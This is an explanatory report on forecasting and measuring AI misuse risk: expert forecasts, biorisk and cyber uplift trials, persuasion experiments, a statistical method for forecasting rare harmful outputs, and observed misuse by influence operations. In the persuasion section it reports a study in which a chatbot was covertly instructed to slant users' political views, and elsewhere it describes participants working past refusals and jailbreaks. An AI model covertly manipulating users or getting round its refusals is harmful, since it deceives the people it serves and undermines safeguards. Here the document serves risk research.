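Biological and chemical misuse has no equivalent of a cyber range. AISI tracks how well models write laboratory protocols compared with experts with PhDs, but a person still has to carry out the protocol. Only an experiment with people can measure how much the model helps them do it.

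## Predictions by experts and forecasters

There is no trend line for the chance that somebody will start an epidemic with a model's help, so anyone who needs an estimate has to ask people. Researchers usually ask specialists in the subject and "superforecasters", generalists who did very well in past forecasting tournaments, often on geopolitics. Both groups have now made enough predictions about AI to have a track record.

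### The contests of 2021 and 2022

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at Berkeley, launched a contest on the forecasting platform Hypermind, with prizes for predicting the best scores on four benchmarks each June until 2025. One of them, MATH, consists of problems from mathematics contests, and the best model at the time solved 6.9% of them. The forecasters expected 12.7% by June 2022, but the actual figure was 50.3%, as Steinhardt (2022) reported in *AI forecasting one year in*. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, they expected 57.1% and the best model got about 68%. They had considered both results extremely unlikely. However, they overestimated progress on a test of whether image-recognition models can cope with deliberately altered pictures.

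The MATH forecast was partly unlucky, because the 50.3% result came out on the day the question closed. But Steinhardt had also paid another group of forecasters, Samotsvety, to predict the MATH score for 2026, and they had given only about a one-in-four chance that it would be above 50.3%.

People who followed AI closely did better the next year. *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023) reports that Steinhardt's predictions for June 2023 were close on both benchmarks, as were those of the crowd on Metaculus, a public forecasting site. The Hypermind forecasters' predictions for MMLU were again far too low.

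The Forecasting Research Institute ran a larger tournament in 2022, with 169 specialists and superforecasters. By 2025 it could score 38 of the 172 questions, and it published the results in *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. On four AI questions, the specialists had given an average probability of 24.6% to the outcomes that occurred, and the superforecasters had given 9.7%. The superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance that AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which it did in July of that year.

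Across all 38 questions, though, the two groups were about equally accurate. Both overestimated progress in green hydrogen and in capturing carbon dioxide from the air. Superforecasters often start from past rates of change, which works well for most subjects but may have misled them about AI.

### One-year forecasts for 2025 and 2026

At the end of 2024 the AI Digest, a website about AI progress, asked its readers to predict the state of AI a year later, and 421 people answered. The table uses figures from Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*.

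| Benchmark | Score when the survey began | Median forecast | Actual score |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine-learning research (human experts = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, software bugs | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, hacking exercises | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, everyday computer use | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

These forecasts were much more accurate than the ones from 2021. Some respondents had help because OpenAI announced its o3 model in December 2024, while the survey was still open, and o3 raised the FrontierMath score to 24%. The forecasts were least accurate on hacking. Epoch AI read the reasons that a few dozen people gave and found that many had expected developers to avoid publishing high Cybench scores for fear of scrutiny. Others had assumed that the exercises were hard and had not looked at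 the trend.

Some well-informed people predicted faster progress than occurred. Cotra, who came third of the 421, wrote on the blog Planned Obsolescence that her forecasts had been too high on nearly every benchmark. *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario in which AI takes over AI research, predicted a score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025. The best actual score was 74.5%, according to the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*.

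The forecasts for 2026 have mostly been too low. In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a standing group of specialists, superforecasters and members of the public, how long METR's 80% time horizon would be by the end of the year. The specialists' median forecast was 3.4 hours, up from 1.5 hours when the survey opened. Three days before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3 hours 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview, according to the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*.

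An earlier LEAP survey, *Wave 2* (2025), asked 277 specialists in August and September 2025 about the Millennium Prize Problems, mathematical problems that each carry a million-dollar prize. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the median specialist gave a 60% chance that AI would solve one, or substantially help to solve one, by 2040. Spread evenly over the period, that is about 6% a year. About a year after the survey, in September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* reports that some 10,000 AI agents found the solution in 88 hours.

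Forecasts of when AI will reach a milestone can make experts seem to underestimate AI more consistently than they do. A question such as "will this happen by 2040?" can be settled early only if the event happens. Anyone who collects such forecasts in 2026 will therefore find the ones that were too slow, while the ones that were too fast won't show up as errors for years. Questions about the state of AI on a fixed date don't have this problem, and the record on them is more mixed. Generalists forecasting several years ahead have been far too low on AI benchmarks, and people who follow the field closely have been roughly right about the next year, with errors in both directions.

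The AI Digest's readers were not typical experts, since half of them expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. Their long-term expectations don't seem to explain their accuracy, though, because the respondents who expected this milestone after 2030 predicted the 2025 results about as well as the others.

### The 2025 biorisk study

A developer worried about biological weapons needs to know when a new ability will arrive and how much it raises the risk of an attack. For the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (2025), Bridget Williams and colleagues put both questions to 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity and 22 top generalist forecasters. Most of the specialists had doctorates, and 59% had expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology.

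The participants first estimated the chance that a human accident or attack would cause an epidemic in 2028 that killed more than 100,000 people. They then estimated it again under 13 scenarios, each supposing that AI had achieved a particular result by early 2026. In one, a model matched the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about what has gone wrong in a laboratory experiment.

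The median specialist estimated a 0.3% annual chance of an epidemic that kills at least 100,000 people, rising to 1.5% if a model matched the virologists. That increase of 1.2 percentage points amounts to at least 1,200 more expected deaths a year. Several other scenarios raised the estimate by a similar amount.

Most participants expected no model to match the virologists until after 2030. The institute then tested existing models with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and found that o3 had matched them by April 2025, months after the survey. Models could probably also answer long questions about creating biological threats, a second ability on the list. The institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* presents this as experts underestimating models that already existed. That is a worse error than misjudging the future, because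 testing the models first could have prevented it.

The part about safeguards used a different scenario, in which AI had enabled half of a group of non-experts to make live influenza virus. This raised the median specialist's estimate to 1.25%. It fell back to 0.4% if two things also happened:

- Developers had to keep the weights of frontier models closed and protect the models against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get round a model's refusals.
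- The major economies required companies that sell synthetic DNA and similar material to screen their customers and orders.

Together, these measures would remove about nine-tenths of the added risk. The abstract of *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* gives the 0.4% directly after the 1.5%, so a reader could easily mistake it for the result of safeguards in the virology scenario. The 0.4% also depends on screening, so closed weights can't be credited with the whole reduction. Keeping weights closed is a demanding condition, since companies such as Moonshot publish theirs.

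The specialists' answers imply that o3's result should have raised their estimate about fivefold, but nobody has asked them whether it did. The institute surveyed another 77 people some months after that result, using a slightly broader definition of the disaster, and their median estimate for 2028 was still 0.3%.

This may be because the two groups were made up differently, or because people overreact to hypotheticals. Someone who thinks an ability is five years away will imagine a much more dangerous world when asked to suppose it exists next year. When the ability arrives and nothing terrible happens, the test seems less important than it did before.

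### Predicting how much a model helps

The 77 people in the later survey also predicted the result of an actual experiment, so their forecasts can be checked. The nonprofit Active Site was testing whether language models helped 153 novices with laboratory tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity specialists and 17 virologists what share of the novices would complete all three core tasks (*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*).

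| | With internet only | With internet and language models |
|---|---|---|
| Median virologist | 30% | 40% |
| Median superforecaster | 8% | 16% |
| Median of all 77 | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The forecasters had expected the models to more than double the success rate, but the difference between the two actual results was not statistically significant. They had greatly overestimated how much the models would help a beginner in the lab. In the earlier virology forecast, people made the opposite error and expected models to take years longer than they did to answer virologists' questions.

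The virologists did worst, though the ranking of the groups is uncertain because there were only 17 virologists. They may have forgotten how hard the work is for someone who has never done it. Superforecasters had done worse than AI specialists at forecasting benchmark results, so neither group deserves more weight on every question.

After learning the results, 26 of the 65 people who answered again lowered their estimate of the chance of a major outbreak, 30 did not change it and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. They had also estimated the chance if a repeat with newer models found a success rate of 25% with language models and 5% without, and the median was 0.7%. They expected the success rate with language models to be only 7% in 2026 and 11% in 2030, predictions that can be tested in the next such experiment.

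The AI Digest survey shows how easily people confuse capability with harm. Respondents gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating for biological, chemical and nuclear risk from medium to high during 2025, and OpenAI did raise it. Epoch AI counts this as an underestimate of how much models help non-experts, but a 30% forecast isn't badly wrong when the event happens. The rating is also OpenAI's judgement of its own model, and Active Site's experiment, which used models from mid-2025, measured no such help to non-experts.

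Forecasters have both underestimated and overestimated AI's effects outside the laboratory. The same respondents expected the combined revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach an annual rate of $16 billion by the end of 2025, but it reached $30.4 billion. They expected 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's biggest problem, but about 0.6% did. So a developer can't adjust people's estimates of harm by the factor by which they underestimated benchmark scores.

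### Official warnings about hacking

Governments also publish forecasts, often with less detail, but Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) uses words that stand for fixed ranges of probability. In *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat*, from January 2024, the NCSC judged it "almost certain" that AI would increase the volume and impact of cyber attacks over the next two years. This forecast would have been hard to get wrong, since the NCSC didn't say how large the increase would be. Assuming no major breakthrough, it also judged more advanced uses of AI unlikely before 2025.

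The centre made a riskier forecast in May 2025, in *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*. It judged advanced attacks automated from start to finish "unlikely" by 2027, because skilled people would still have to take part. On the official scale, "unlikely" means a chance of roughly 25% to 35%. Within a year Mythos Preview had completed AISI's 32-step network attack, and the break-in at Hugging Face followed in July 2026. The centre did not define "advanced", so it is debatable whether the Hugging Face attack counts. But the models' ability grew faster than the forecast's wording suggested, and a company that ignored the threat until 2027 because the centre called it "unlikely" would have been badly prepared.

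On 22 June 2026 the heads of the cyber security agencies in the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) published a warning, *The AI shift in cyber risk*. They predicted that frontier models would exceed the industry's expectations and transform both attack and defence, and added, "The timeline is not years, it is months."

The agencies' statement is about frontier models in general. It gives no probability, no date for public access and no level of ability that would count as a transformation. People have often retold it as a warning that AI models built for hacking were months away, and CyberScoop's *Intel agencies* reported that the agencies expected the hacking abilities of restricted models to be broadly available to the public within the year, but neither claim is in the statement. CyberScoop also notes that the agencies cited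 no secret evidence.

Events since then fit the warning. Two OpenAI models, for example, have succeeded on AISI's hardest range. AISI also found that Kimi K3.1 Pro, a Chinese model, performed comparably to Claude Mythos 5, which gives some support to CyberScoop's stronger version of the warning. NSA's *News & Highlights* (2026) records that in September three American agencies accused Chinese companies of industrial-scale distillation, that is, of training their own models on the outputs of US frontier models.

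Still, the agencies deserve only limited credit as forecasters. Mythos Preview had shown what it could do two months before they wrote, and nobody could have proved their forecast wrong, because "industry expectations" isn't a number. The agencies told defenders to install security fixes faster, disconnect systems that don't need to be online and replace unsupported software, which is good advice whether the attacks come in three months or eleven. But a developer deciding how long to hold back a model needs to know how soon the attacks will come.

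Forecasts of government action have the same difficulty with definitions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports a LEAP survey that closed on 10 June 2026. The median specialist gave a 25% chance that the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2028, and 50% by 2030. Two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The suspension didn't count as restricting an initial release, because Anthropic had already released both models. The question is still open, but a developer who had planned for a couple of years without government intervention would already have been unprepared.

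### Why nobody can score a 0.3% forecast

Suppose one forecaster puts the chance of a human-caused epidemic at 0.3% a year and another at 1.5%. A year without one favours the first forecaster by a factor of only 1.012, the ratio of 99.7% to 98.5%. It would take about 250 such years to favour the first by 20 to 1. A single epidemic would favour the second by 5 to 1, but only once investigators agreed that people had caused it, and they still disagree about the origin of Covid-19.

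Over 50 years, however, the forecast of 0.3% a year implies a 14% chance of at least one such epidemic, and the forecast of 1.5% a year implies a 53% chance.

Until an unlikely event occurs, a forecaster who always predicts that nothing will happen scores very well. In the 2022 tournament, individual forecasters failed to beat a rule that assumed no change, partly because many of the questions were about unlikely events that did not occur. Scoring well on such questions does not make the rule reliable for forecasting catastrophes.

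Forecasters' accuracy on other questions is little help in deciding whose estimates of disaster to trust. The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between accuracy on the tournament's short-term questions and views on long-term risk. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that the specialists and superforecasters spent four months discussing their reasons, with incentives to share their best ones, and neither group changed the other's views much.

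A median can hide this disagreement. In the survey behind the laboratory forecasts, the median estimate of the chance of a major outbreak was 0.3%, but the middle half of the estimates ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range. The median doesn't settle a release decision if the release makes sense at one end of that range and not at the other. The range narrowed a great deal after respondents saw the experiment's result and each other's forecasts. They may have partly learned from the new information and partly drifted towards the group, but the survey can't separate the two effects.

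Conditional estimates are even harder to check, because nobody can observe 2028 both with and without the safeguards. The 0.4% and 1.25% estimates are a useful record of what specialists believe about safeguards, but nobody has measured the difference.

Forecasters can be scored on their predictions about the steps that lead to harm, such as the success rate in the next laboratory trial. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) recommends frequent tournaments on questions that resolve within six to 24 months, with separate records for each type of forecaster. Such tournaments may soon be cheap to run, since the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* suggests that AI models can do much of the forecasting.

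Some harms are also common enough to count every year. Americans reported nearly $21 billion in losses from cyber-enabled crime to the FBI in 2025, about twice the figure for 2022. In the LEAP survey of June 2026, the median specialist expected $25 billion for 2026 if AI progress is slow through 2030 and $31 billion if it is rapid. For 2031, the median forecasts were $46 billion and $70 billion. The FBI's total for 2026 will be the first check on these forecasts, although it won't show how much of the money criminals would have stolen without AI.

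## Controlled tests of how much models help with misuse

Researchers can measure how much a model helps people with a harmful task instead of asking experts to guess. In an uplift trial, they randomly divide participants into two groups, give both the same task and let only one use the model. The difference in results is the uplift. The comparison group can use whatever people already have, usually the internet, so a trial comes closer than a benchmark to measuring marginal risk. But nobody can run a trial of a real attack, and the substitute tasks can make a model look more or less dangerous than it is.

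### What can go wrong in a trial

Trials with people take months, so developers usually start with quicker tests. *Frontier Capability Assessments*, published by the Frontier Model Forum (an association of AI companies), describes the usual options. A developer can compare the new model's benchmark scores with those of an older model that it already considers safe. If the new model is clearly stronger, the developer can test it for particular skills that experts think attackers lack. The most demanding option is to simulate a large part of an attack, with some participants using the model and others working without it.

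A trial needs many people to detect a model's effect if success is rare. Suppose 5% of novices can do a task with the internet alone and a model raises this to 10%. By the usual statistical standard, a trial needs about 430 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Most trials in biology and hacking have had fewer than 80.

A task can also be too hard to show whether models help. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest et al., 2026) reports a trial that RAND, an American policy research organisation, ran for AISI. From September 2025 to January 2026, 157 people, half of them with AI models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, attempted three simulated attacks. Almost nobody finished the harder attacks, with or without AI. On the easiest, the completion rate with AI was 18 percentage points higher among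 novices and 5 points higher among technically trained participants, but the estimates were generally not statistically significant.

Half of the participants with AI ran into refusals, and 40% of those had to follow up at least three times. The trial therefore measured the models' safeguards together with their abilities, which is the right test for a hosted model. To assess open weights, researchers need to test a version that doesn't refuse.

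In biology, researchers have to replace the dangerous task with a safer one, such as a written plan, a set of exam questions or work with a harmless virus. Participants may get a fully equipped laboratory, which an attacker would have to set up in secret. But they have only a few weeks, while an attacker might have years.

### Trials of written plans

The earliest biology trials tested whether people could plan how to create or use a biological weapon. OpenAI and RAND published theirs in early 2024, and Anthropic has run several since.

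| Model | Participants | Result compared with internet only |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | 50 biologists with doctorates, 50 students | Accuracy up by 0.88 points out of 10 for biologists and 0.25 for students, not significant |
| Two models from 2023 (RAND) | 36 people | One model slightly raised scores and the other slightly lowered them, not significant |
| Claude Opus 4 (Anthropic, 2025) | 8 to 10 per group | Much higher scores and far fewer critical failures |
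| Claude Opus 4.5 (Anthropic, 2025) | Biologists with doctorates | 1.97 times as good |
| Claude Mythos Preview (Anthropic, 2026) | 33 biologists with doctorates | Average score of 0.64 against 0.37, significant |

In the Opus 4 trial, participants had up to two days to draft a plan, and one group used a version of Claude without safeguards. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) reports that the consultancy Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed rubric. The institute compared seven developers and credited only Anthropic with running such a trial, although OpenAI had published one for GPT-4.

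Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) presents the Opus 4 result as an important update to RAND's because models had improved so much since late 2023. But RAND's participants used public models that sometimes refused to help, so the lack of safeguards in the Anthropic trial may explain part of the difference. The Anthropic trial was very small, and writing a plan requires no materials or laboratory skill and little persistence. Graders judged that even the best plans written with Mythos Preview were not fully workable.

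### The same generation of models on a computer and in a laboratory

Two larger trials used models from mid-2025, including OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4. Their results were very different, probably mainly because they used different tasks.

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave 57 novices hard biology problems to solve on a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Models raised accuracy from about 5% to over 17%, or about 3.4-fold. The paper describes this as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is the ratio of the odds of a right answer (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87).

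On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices scored 5% with the internet and 28% with models, while virologists without AI scored 22%. Yet models working alone often did better than novices using them. On a molecular biology test, the best model scored 49% alone, while novices using models scored 25%. More skilled users could presumably have scored higher with the same models.

The models gave no benefit on a long virology design problem, where the internet-only group scored 58% and the assisted group 53%. Both groups had received the key scientific paper, and Zhang and colleagues suspect this removed much of the work a model helps with, which is finding the right literature. They had also accidentally left out part of the instructions, so the comparison is not very reliable.

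They conclude that safeguards hardly hindered anyone, because 89.6% of the novices with models gave no sign of difficulty in getting past them. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the figure would include any novices who never triggered a refusal, and someone asking for help with an actual weapon would probably trigger more refusals.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the laboratory trial, run by Active Site, whose result the forecasters had overestimated. In the trial, 153 people with very little laboratory experience worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. They attempted five tasks that together imitate the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence. Their only instruction was safety training and a short course on using language models. 77 participants could use the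 latest models, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests, and the other 76 had the internet with AI tools blocked. The staff who scored the results didn't know who had used a model.

Four people with models and five without completed the three core tasks. The success rate with models was 0.79 times the rate without, with a 95% interval of 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with anything from a cut of about three-quarters to a 2.6-fold increase. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% and 40%. With so few successes, they had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

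The partial results favoured the group with models. In the cell-culture task, 69% of the people with models succeeded, compared with 55% of the others (P = 0.059), and they did so about six days sooner. The researchers broke the work into 22 steps, and a larger share of the group with models completed 21 of them. After the trial, the researchers designed an analysis that pooled all five tasks. They estimated that models make success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with an interval of 0.74 to 2.62.

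The same generation of models more than tripled novices' accuracy on computer-based tasks but had at most a modest effect in the laboratory. Novices often can't tell when a model's answer is wrong or think of the right follow-up question. Some skills are also easier to learn by watching, and both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Participants who used the models more did no better on the cell-culture task.

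AISI has reported more worrying results. According to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds*, models made non-experts almost five times as likely to write a feasible protocol for recreating a virus. AISI also reported that beginners had managed difficult laboratory work with a model's help. The first finding is about writing instructions and fits the results of Zhang and colleagues. The second shows that novices can succeed at lab work with a model, but the reported statement includes no comparison with novices working without one.

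### What a null result on an old model says about a new one

In November 2026, researchers at SecureBio and RAND published *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), a reanalysis of the Active Site trial based on participants' laboratory notebooks and conversations with the models. The original analysis had counted 56 people in the group with models as correctly completing a planning step that could be done entirely on a computer. The notebooks showed that only 29 had started their last attempt with a workable plan, and 12 of them succeeded. The success rate for the hands-on part could therefore be as high as 41%, compared with 21% if all 56 had planned correctly.

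The reanalysis suggests that bad advice was a large part of what stopped the novices in the trial. People had read the trial as proof that novices can't make viruses because they lack laboratory skill, which a chatbot can't pass on. The 41% may be too high for novices in general, since those who planned well may also have been more careful in the lab. But Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make the mistakes in question and answer badly worded questions better.

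A null result puts an upper limit on how much the tested models could have helped the participants. Whether it still holds a year later depends on why the participants failed. If the models gave wrong answers, the result may no longer hold after the next release. If participants contaminated their samples, it should hold for longer, at least until models can watch people work and correct them. A developer can easily check the first explanation by giving its new model the questions that earlier participants asked, but it needs new participants to check the second. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as a worst-case estimate of the risk from frontier models.

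Laboratory trials are also too slow to guide each release. During this trial, OpenAI released GPT-5 and Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.1. By the time the results came out in February 2026, Anthropic had released Opus 4.6.

It is hard to tell whether uplift has grown as fast as benchmark scores. Epoch AI found that models mostly scored below human experts on public biology benchmarks in early 2023 but have since passed the experts on most of them. According to METR (2026), o3 outscored 94% of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities. Help with written plans has clearly grown too, from an effect too small to detect with GPT-4 to a large one with Opus 4. For laboratory work there has been only one sizeable public trial, which isn't enough to measure a rate of growth.

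Even when trials are repeated, growth can be hidden if researchers report only the ratio between the scores of people who used the model and people who had only the internet. The ratio was 1.73 for Mythos Preview and 1.97 for Opus 4.5, but this doesn't show that Mythos Preview helps less. The tasks were different, and if a group scores 0.5 out of 1 with the internet alone, the ratio can't exceed 2. The share of people who complete the whole task is a better measure for a release decision, because it shows how many more people could do harm.

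Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, found that many biology benchmark tasks no longer distinguish one model from another, but that recent gains were concentrated in the difficult tasks thought to matter most for real risks. Together with the SecureBio reanalysis, this finding is a reason to expect more uplift from current models than the 2025 trial measured. The forecasters whom Parry and colleagues surveyed had not seen the reanalysis when they predicted little improvement with 2026 models.

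### Persuasion when people agree to talk

Persuasion is easier to test, because researchers can use the real task and recruit thousands of people online. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), 6,923 people held nearly 19,000 text conversations with either an AI model or a human persuader. In the main experiments, participants rated their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, which typically lasted 14 minutes. The researchers compared the change in these ratings with the change among people who had chatted about something neutral.

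The strongest human opponents were 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. They helped choose the issues, got eight hours of paid preparation and could win up to £1,000. They moved opinion by 8.3 points, and AI moved it 4.6 points more (95% interval 3.1 to 6.1). Most of the debaters then returned for eight hours of coaching, in which they practised against the AI and saw what it would have written in their place. After the coaching, AI still moved opinion 4.1 points more than they did.

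The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it writes. It wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 and took a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it only tied with the coached debaters, and it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37. The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. People were largely unable to tell which claims were false, so readers may also fail to spot falsehoods in AI propaganda.

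AI also raised more money than professional canvassers. Participants talked to either Claude Opus 4.6 or a canvasser from a fundraising firm, and could then donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, the canvassers increased donations by 6.6 pence per person and the AI by 21.3 pence.

Five to ten months later, AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. About four and a half months after the fundraising conversations, neither AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation.

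These results apply to people whom researchers paid to have a political conversation. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) found that frontier models persuade better than standard campaign advertisements, but that finding also applies to paid participants. Outside a study, people can ignore the message or change the subject.

### Persuasion during ordinary use

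Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested whether a chatbot's operator can change users' political views by quietly slanting its answers. They built a chatbot and randomly assigned 3,160 American voters to three groups. For eight weeks, one group's chatbot argued against each user's view on universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone, but only when the subject fitted naturally into the conversation. The other two groups used a normal chatbot, and at the end one of them had a single conversation in which a chatbot openly argued against their view.

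The eight weeks of covert persuasion moved support for a basic income 1 percentage point in the intended direction (interval −1.6 to 3.7), while the open conversation moved it 21 points (interval 16.9 to 24.9). On a more sensitive scale combining three questions, the covert effect was 0.034 standard deviations, which was barely statistically significant, and the open effect was 0.36.

The covert chatbot had few opportunities to persuade its users about basic income. After five weeks, only a third of them had had a conversation that mentioned the subject, so the researchers added an economics story to the chatbot's daily news digest and suggested economic topics on its home page. Even then, 40% of users never encountered the subject.

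Limited exposure explains only part of the gap between the covert and open effects. If the whole covert effect came from the 60% of people who encountered the chatbot's argument, their opinions moved by about 0.057 standard deviations, only a sixth of the open effect. The chatbot was allowed to raise its argument at most once per conversation, and only in passing. In a side experiment, the researchers paid people to discuss social media with a chatbot that had similar covert instructions. This moved opinion by 0.17 standard deviations, so a slanted chatbot can persuade people who spend time on its subject.

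Comparing 1 point with 21 also exaggerates the difference in lasting influence, because Velez and colleagues measured the open effect immediately after the conversation. If that effect faded as much as those in the study by Hackenburg and colleagues, only about 3 points would remain after several months. Nobody has measured whether the covert effect fades at the same rate.

Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger AI persuasion poses to democracies. Their result supports this conclusion when a company secretly slants a general-purpose chatbot, but it is less relevant to a campaign or fraudster who contacts people about one subject and needs only a few replies. The experiments with debaters and canvassers are more relevant to these users, provided that the people who reply are willing to read long messages.

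### Forecasting outputs too rare to appear in tests

A model may refuse a dangerous request thousands of times during testing and then answer it once after release, when it handles billions of requests a day. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a method developed at Anthropic for estimating this risk before such an answer appears.

A model's answers vary, so the same request can get a refusal one time and a harmful answer another. The chance that a request produces the harmful answer is called its elicitation probability, p. If p is one in 10,000, a hundred attempts will probably all fail, but 10,000 attempts have a 63% chance of at least one success. Researchers can estimate p by sampling many answers, or calculate the probability of a particular harmful answer directly from the model.

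Most of the risk comes from the few requests with the highest probabilities, which a small test is unlikely to include. Jones and colleagues therefore extrapolate from the worst requests in the test. They first convert each probability into a score:

ψ = −log(−log p)

Statistical theory suggests that, among the highest scores, the logarithm of the share of requests scoring above ψ falls roughly in a straight line, aψ + b. The researchers fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the test. The score that only one request in n exceeds is then:

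ψ(n) = −(log n + b) / a

- n is the number of requests the forecast covers.
- a is the slope of the line. It is negative, because higher scores are rarer.
- b sets the height of the line.

Converting the score ψ back to a probability gives the forecast for the worst of n requests, p = e^(−e^(−ψ)). Under this formula, every tenfold increase in requests multiplies the logarithm of p by the same factor, which is two-thirds in the invented example below.

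| Number of requests | Logarithm of p (base 10) | Chance that the worst request works |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (tested) | −6 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 (tested) | −4 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 (forecast) | −2.67 | 1 in 464 |
| 100,000 (forecast) | −1.78 | 1 in 60 |

A model that refuses all 1,000 requests in a test may still be unsafe. The forecast is that 100,000 requests will probably include one that works about once in 60 attempts.

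To test the method, Jones and colleagues had a model write requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, then used small samples of these requests to forecast the worst case in much larger samples. When they forecast from 900 requests to 90,000, their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true probability in 86% of the misuse cases. Across all the sample sizes they tried for the worst request, 72% of forecasts were that close, and the average error was 1.7 powers of ten, or about 50-fold. An average that high means some of the other 28% must have been wrong by a factor of a thousand or more. About a third of the forecasts underestimated the risk, which is more dangerous than overestimating it.

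The method assumes that requests after release will resemble the ones in the test. Real attackers learn from refusals and share what works, so they can find successful requests much faster than random sampling would. A harmful answer also does not necessarily make someone more able to cause harm. Most people in the laboratory trial failed even though they had models without safety filters.

Anthropic's *Forecasting rare language model behaviors*, a summary for general readers, compares the method to measuring a lake's temperature at several shallow depths and predicting how cold it is further down. Jones and colleagues checked forecasts for up to 90,000 requests. A service with a billion requests a day handles more than 10,000 times that number daily.

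## Misuse observed in deployed models

A company that hosts a model can see what its users ask for, so it can compare the misuse it predicted with what it observes. OpenAI and Anthropic publish threat reports on the criminals and government agents they have caught using their models. Security firms and government agencies add figures from victims.

### What OpenAI expected of GPT-3

When OpenAI opened GPT-3 to outside programmers in 2020, it worried most about influence operations, which are covert campaigns to sway political opinion. It also worried that people would use Codex, its programming model, to write malware, and it designed its rules and detection around these risks. OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) reports that the company had stopped hundreds of people and groups, whose purposes were much more varied than propaganda and included spam for dubious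 medical products and role-play of racist fantasies. OpenAI had foreseen some of these uses but had not expected them to be so common.

OpenAI also misjudged which texts would be dangerous. It limited the length of GPT-3's output because earlier propagandists had written long misleading articles by hand. A pilot study then showed that the limit had little effect on how often users broke the rules. OpenAI came to think that short posts drawing attention to misleading content might be the greater risk.

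OpenAI gave no figures for each kind of misuse, so outsiders can't tell how wrong its expectations were. But it had looked hardest for propaganda and malware, so the other kinds were probably even more common than it found.

The predicted misuse was occurring by 2026. The case studies in OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) include four covert influence operations and three entries on scams. These counts may not reflect how common each kind of misuse is, because companies choose which cases to write up, and a foreign propaganda campaign makes a more interesting case study than medical spam.

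### Influence operations and their reach

OpenAI rates influence operations on the six-category Breakout Scale, which measures how far a campaign's message spreads beyond the accounts that started it. The table shows four of these ratings.

| Operation | Category | What OpenAI found |
|---|---|---|
| China-linked posts attacking OpenAI | 1 | One platform, and little or no engagement with most posts |
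| Focus Lens News, a fake news outlet | Low 2 | Several platforms, but little sign that real people shared the content |
| A Russian fake think tank | Low 3 | Few views for typical posts; 10,000 to 20,000 subscribers on related Telegram channels |
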